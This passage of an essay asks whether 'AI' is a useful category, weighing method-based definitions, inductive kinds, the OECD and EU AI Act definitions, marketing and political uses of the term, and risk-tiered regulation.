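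They also compare AI with human intelligence, which they say has several forms. In animals, vision evolved hundreds of millions of years before language. But developers don't have to repeat that history, and one multimodal model can now handle both pictures and text. The comparison suggests that abilities can be separate, but we have to test whether they are separate in a particular AI system.

Court and colleagues object to the label because it hides differences that matter to buyers. A translation system must preserve the meaning of a message, while a dialogue system must produce a suitable reply. A city official who has had a fluent conversation with a chatbot might assume that an "AI-powered" translator will work just as well in Nepali. The label would have encouraged that mistake, although one can still reasonably infer from its association with machine learning how the translator is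 likely to fail.

The linguist Emily Bender says in *Artificial Intelligence* (Bender, 2026) that the name "AI" covers unrelated technologies, including protein prediction, chess programs, recommendation systems, face matching and LLMs. She writes that "even if some of them use similar components, they are all purpose-built". People who think one technology does all these jobs may imagine something that can learn as flexibly as a person.

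Bender is right that success in one system on her list is not evidence about the others, and her argument holds for AlphaFold and a face-matching program. It is less convincing for an LLM, which is one item on the list but can do several of the jobs. The same trained model can translate a letter, write a program and play chess, though it may play badly.

*What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) separates three problems with the word "AI". First, its reference is unclear. Someone who says "AI uses too much electricity" could mean a chatbot, a data centre or the whole industry, and may switch between them without noticing. Second, the concept is unclear, because there are no agreed conditions that a system has to meet to count as AI. Third, the systems may have no common nature, even if everyone agreed on which ones to include.

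Solving one of these problems doesn't necessarily solve the others. A law could make clear what it refers to by listing exactly which programs it covers, without showing that they have anything important in common. Two people could agree on a concept of AI and still disagree about which product a protester's placard refers to.

### Systems at the edges of the method criterion

If we defined AI as systems that developers train by gradient descent and backpropagation, we would leave out rule-based planners, which need no training. For a delivery robot, an engineer might list actions such as "load the parcel" and "drive to the depot", along with the conditions each action requires and the changes it makes. The planner then searches for a sequence of actions that gets the parcel to the customer. The General Problem Solver worked in a similar way, and planning has been part of AI research since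 the field began.

The definition would also exclude most gradient-boosted trees, such as those XGBoost builds. They learn from examples but have no layers of weights for backpropagation to adjust. If a bank replaced its XGBoost fraud detector with a neural network, the detector would become AI under this definition, even if it made the same decisions.

Stockfish, the chess program, had no neural network until 2020. If AI were defined by the use of neural networks, Stockfish would have counted as AI only from that year, although it was already far stronger than any human player. Other systems combine methods. AlphaGo used both deep learning and tree search, an older technique that examines possible sequences of moves.

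The criterion can also include too much. Engineers use gradient descent to choose the shape of a lens or an aircraft wing, and few people would call the software they use AI. Requiring a neural network would exclude most of these uses, but it would still leave out the planner and XGBoost.

We could look for something more basic that all AI systems share. Vannuccini and Prytkova (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence's New Clothes?*, say that any AI technology needs algorithms, computing power, data and a "domain structure", meaning the problem environment and the actions available in it. This description covers both rule-based and learning systems, but it also fits a payroll program, which has algorithms, computing power and data and works within a fixed set of permitted actions. The description may be useful for studying the industry, as Vannuccini and Prytkova do, but it is too broad to separate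 AI from other software.

We also can't tell from a system's method how many kinds of task it can do, because a general method can produce a narrow system, as it did with the bank's fraud detector. The use of transformers in more fields is therefore evidence that the method is spreading, but we need separate evidence that individual systems are becoming more general.

### What the category lets us infer

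A better way to judge a category is to ask what we can infer from knowing that something belongs to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* describes a view on which real kinds justify scientific inferences. For example, we can expect a copper wire to conduct electricity because other pieces of copper do, but we can infer very little about a wire if we know only that it came from a blue box.

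Things that people make can also form useful categories. The philosopher John Pollock uses the term "inductive kind" for both natural kinds and kinds of artefact that work similarly. AI passes this test if knowing that a system is AI gives us better expectations about it than knowing only that it is software, even if AI isn't a natural kind like copper.

A category can be more or less useful. Suppose 80% of AI systems learn from data and the other 20% follow hand-written rules. Suppose also that an attacker could change the behaviour of 90% of the learning systems, but none of the rule-based ones, by adding false training examples. If we know only that a system is AI, the chance that it is vulnerable is 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%. If we know that it learns from data, the chance is 90%. Classifying a system as AI therefore helps us predict whether it is vulnerable, but classifying it as machine learning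 helps more.

The table applies this test to five properties of LLMs.

| Property | LLM | Narrow system | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training failures | Often does worse on unfamiliar data, and false training examples can corrupt it | A trained fraud detector has the same problems; a rule-based planner has no training data | Yes, to most systems that learn from data |
| Hardware needs | Many specialised chips for training | XGBoost can run on an ordinary processor; a large weather model needs specialised chips | In part, to other large neural networks |
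| Range of misuse | Can help with fraud, hacking and propaganda | A fraud detector can wrongly block or approve payments | No |
| Suitable evaluation | Tests of many tasks, and attempts to get round its restrictions | Error rates on later payments, and checks for delay | In part; both need unseen test data, but the tests differ |
| Expected improvement | Recent models have improved on many benchmarks | Depends on the method, the data and the task | Mostly no |

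The first row passes because its failures come from learning from examples, which LLMs and trained detectors both do. But they don't share every failure. A fraud detector can't invent a court case as an LLM can, for example, because it only outputs a number.

An AI system's hardware needs depend on its size and method. Luccioni and LaCroix contrast an LLM with a small XGBoost model, noting that both can help detect breast cancer but differ immensely in environmental impact and economic cost. We could therefore infer almost nothing about a hospital's electricity bill from the fact that it uses AI for this task.

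A system that can be misused in only a few ways can still do harm. A face recogniser may do only one thing, but a government could use it to track political opponents. Lacking one dangerous ability doesn't show that a system is safe, whether it is a face recogniser that can't write propaganda or a chatbot that can't recognise faces.

LLM progress gives little reason to expect similar progress in every narrow system. Chat models, for example, have improved rapidly for years but are still far behind ESMFold at predicting protein structures. LLMs can help narrow systems indirectly, as when researchers adapt an LLM training technique or use a coding agent to build a classifier. To predict how much a narrow system will improve, we would need to know whether it benefits in either of these ways.

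Luccioni and LaCroix give an example of an argument that fails this test. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in 2026 that people who want a sustainable future should "lean into AI", though he expected fossil fuel use to rise for several years. Luccioni and LaCroix reply that the methods most useful for climate research are mainly small predictive models, while LLMs account for much of the demand for new data centres and have shown little use in climate work. If they are right, the climate benefits of small predictive models can't justify the energy used by LLMs.

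Huang could answer that LLMs help climate researchers write software, or that research on large models leads to better weather models. The history of pretraining shows that both are possible. But he would need evidence of how large these indirect benefits are, and calling both kinds of system "AI" isn't evidence of that.

By this test, "AI" is a weak category for predicting how a system will behave. "Machine learning" is better for predicting training failures, and "large neural network" is better for predicting hardware needs. Predicting the range of misuse requires knowing what the particular system can do and what its operator has connected it to.

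### Why the broad name lasts

Governments have practical reasons to use a broad term. The OECD says countries need common terms and definitions to work together on AI and make their rules compatible. Its member countries approved a revised definition of an AI system in November 2023, and the OECD (2024) published a memorandum explaining it the following March.

Under the OECD's definition, an AI system is a machine-based system that "infers" from its input how to produce an output. The output might be a decision, a recommendation, a prediction or a piece of content, and it may affect physical or virtual surroundings. Systems can differ in how autonomous they are and how much they adapt after deployment. For example, the OECD cites recommendation systems that adjust to a person's preferences, but a system doesn't have to keep learning to qualify as AI.

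This definition avoids the main problem with the method criterion because it doesn't require neural networks. The OECD says the term typically includes both machine learning and knowledge-based approaches. XGBoost qualifies because it predicts whether a payment is fraudulent, and a planner may qualify because it works out which actions will reach a goal. A program that holds every payment above €5,000 is harder to classify. It produces a decision, but a person has already decided what it should do with each input, so it arguably infers nothing.

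The OECD's definition contains no measure of breadth, so a fraud detector and a chatbot can both count as AI systems. The OECD wrote it to set out what its recommendation on AI covers, which does not require showing that all these systems have a common nature.

Most regulatory and standards definitions of AI derive from the OECD's work, according to *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. In 2023, Biometric Update's *EU AI Act definition of AI aligns with OECD definition* reported that the European Parliament had agreed on effectively the OECD definition. The final Act's wording is also very close to the OECD's revised version.

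According to Sun and colleagues, this agreement followed a dispute in the EU over whether to cover a broad set of software or only specific techniques. A list of techniques is easier to apply but can become outdated, while a broad description can include programs that nobody intended to regulate. Countries still define AI differently. Luccioni and LaCroix report that South Korea and Kazakhstan define it by its imitation of human cognitive functions, whereas the EU and the United States emphasise autonomy and producing predictions or decisions.

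Conferences and journals also keep the name in use. Bender lists AI conferences that date back to 1969 and journals that cover many methods. A researcher can move from planning to neural networks and still publish in some of the same places. But Bender also describes "AI winters", when funding fell after researchers had promised too much. Work on speech, language and vision continued during them, often without the AI label. Researchers evidently didn't need the name, though it helped to attract money when the field was popular.

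The label can help companies sell products too. Carrigan (2023), in *AI is my big, strong friend, and he's going to beat you up*, quotes the scholar Kate Crawford's observation that marketers use "artificial intelligence" more than researchers do, who more often write "machine learning" in technical papers. A company selling a review classifier may prefer "AI" because it reminds buyers of ChatGPT, even if the classifier uses a much older method.

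The anthropologist Lucy Suchman asks in *The uncontroversial 'thingness' of AI* (2023) why people treat AI as a single thing even while they argue about what it does. She argues that this stable image enables further investment in the techniques associated with AI. In a passage that Downes quotes, she says the term's "strategic vagueness" benefits its promoters because people who are unsure what it refers to have to fill in the meaning themselves.

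Critics can make the same mistake. Luccioni and LaCroix argue that people who protest against AI as one powerful force may strengthen the image that companies use to attract investors. *Creating certainty where there is none* (Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat, 2025) likewise treats AI as a political concept that can mobilise people, and examines how influential technology commentators use it.

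These arguments help explain why the name survives, but a name that serves its promoters can still describe something real. Suchman herself says we can read "AI" fairly specifically, as a label for the currently dominant techniques that extract statistical correlations from large datasets by adjusting parameters. That definition would cover LLMs, AlphaFold and probably XGBoost, but not rule-based planners. Because it refers to the "currently dominant" techniques, it would cover different systems if another method became dominant.

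### Broad laws with narrower classes

One body of law can govern technologies that have little in common. "Medical device" covers both tongue depressors and pacemakers, and the FDA can regulate both because it sorts devices into classes by risk and doesn't demand the same evidence for each. Luccioni and LaCroix's claim that policies meant to govern AI will necessarily fail if "AI" does not refer to a unified class of technologies is therefore too strong.

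A broad law on AI can work the same way. It can give one regulator the power to ask what a system does and who is responsible for it, then set different duties for different kinds of system. For example, Luccioni and LaCroix report that the EU has required providers to mark AI-generated content since August 2026. This duty makes sense for an image generator but not for a fraud detector that produces only a probability.

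*A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) suggests a way to form narrower classes. It points out that a broad kind such as "predictors" would group medical risk scores with matchmaking programs, face recognition and military targeting. Adding detail about what a system does produces smaller kinds, each contained in the one before. For example, predictors include systems that predict financial risk, which in turn include systems that predict whether a card payment is fraudulent. A regulator could then choose the level at which systems need similar tests.

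Classifying AI by task works well for narrow systems. An LLM is harder to classify because it can predict, translate, write code and give medical advice, so it would belong to many classes. That is a good reason for the EU to have a separate legal class for general-purpose models, alongside rules for particular uses.

Subclasses don't settle every dispute about borderline cases. If a law covers an XGBoost detector but not a hand-written rule, two customers whose banks wrongly block their payments could have different rights. Lawmakers can avoid this by regulating the decision, whatever software produces it. Luccioni and LaCroix point to laws with a narrower target, such as Colorado's rules on discrimination in automated hiring. Such laws are easier to aim at a known harm, but they may not cover a new use that a broader law would.

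More specific names would also help buyers. The emergency call centre could have learned more from a description like "machine translation for Modern Standard Arabic and for Nepali in Devanagari script" than from "AI-powered translation in 55 languages". Its staff would have known to test the service with the dialects and alphabets that people in their city use.
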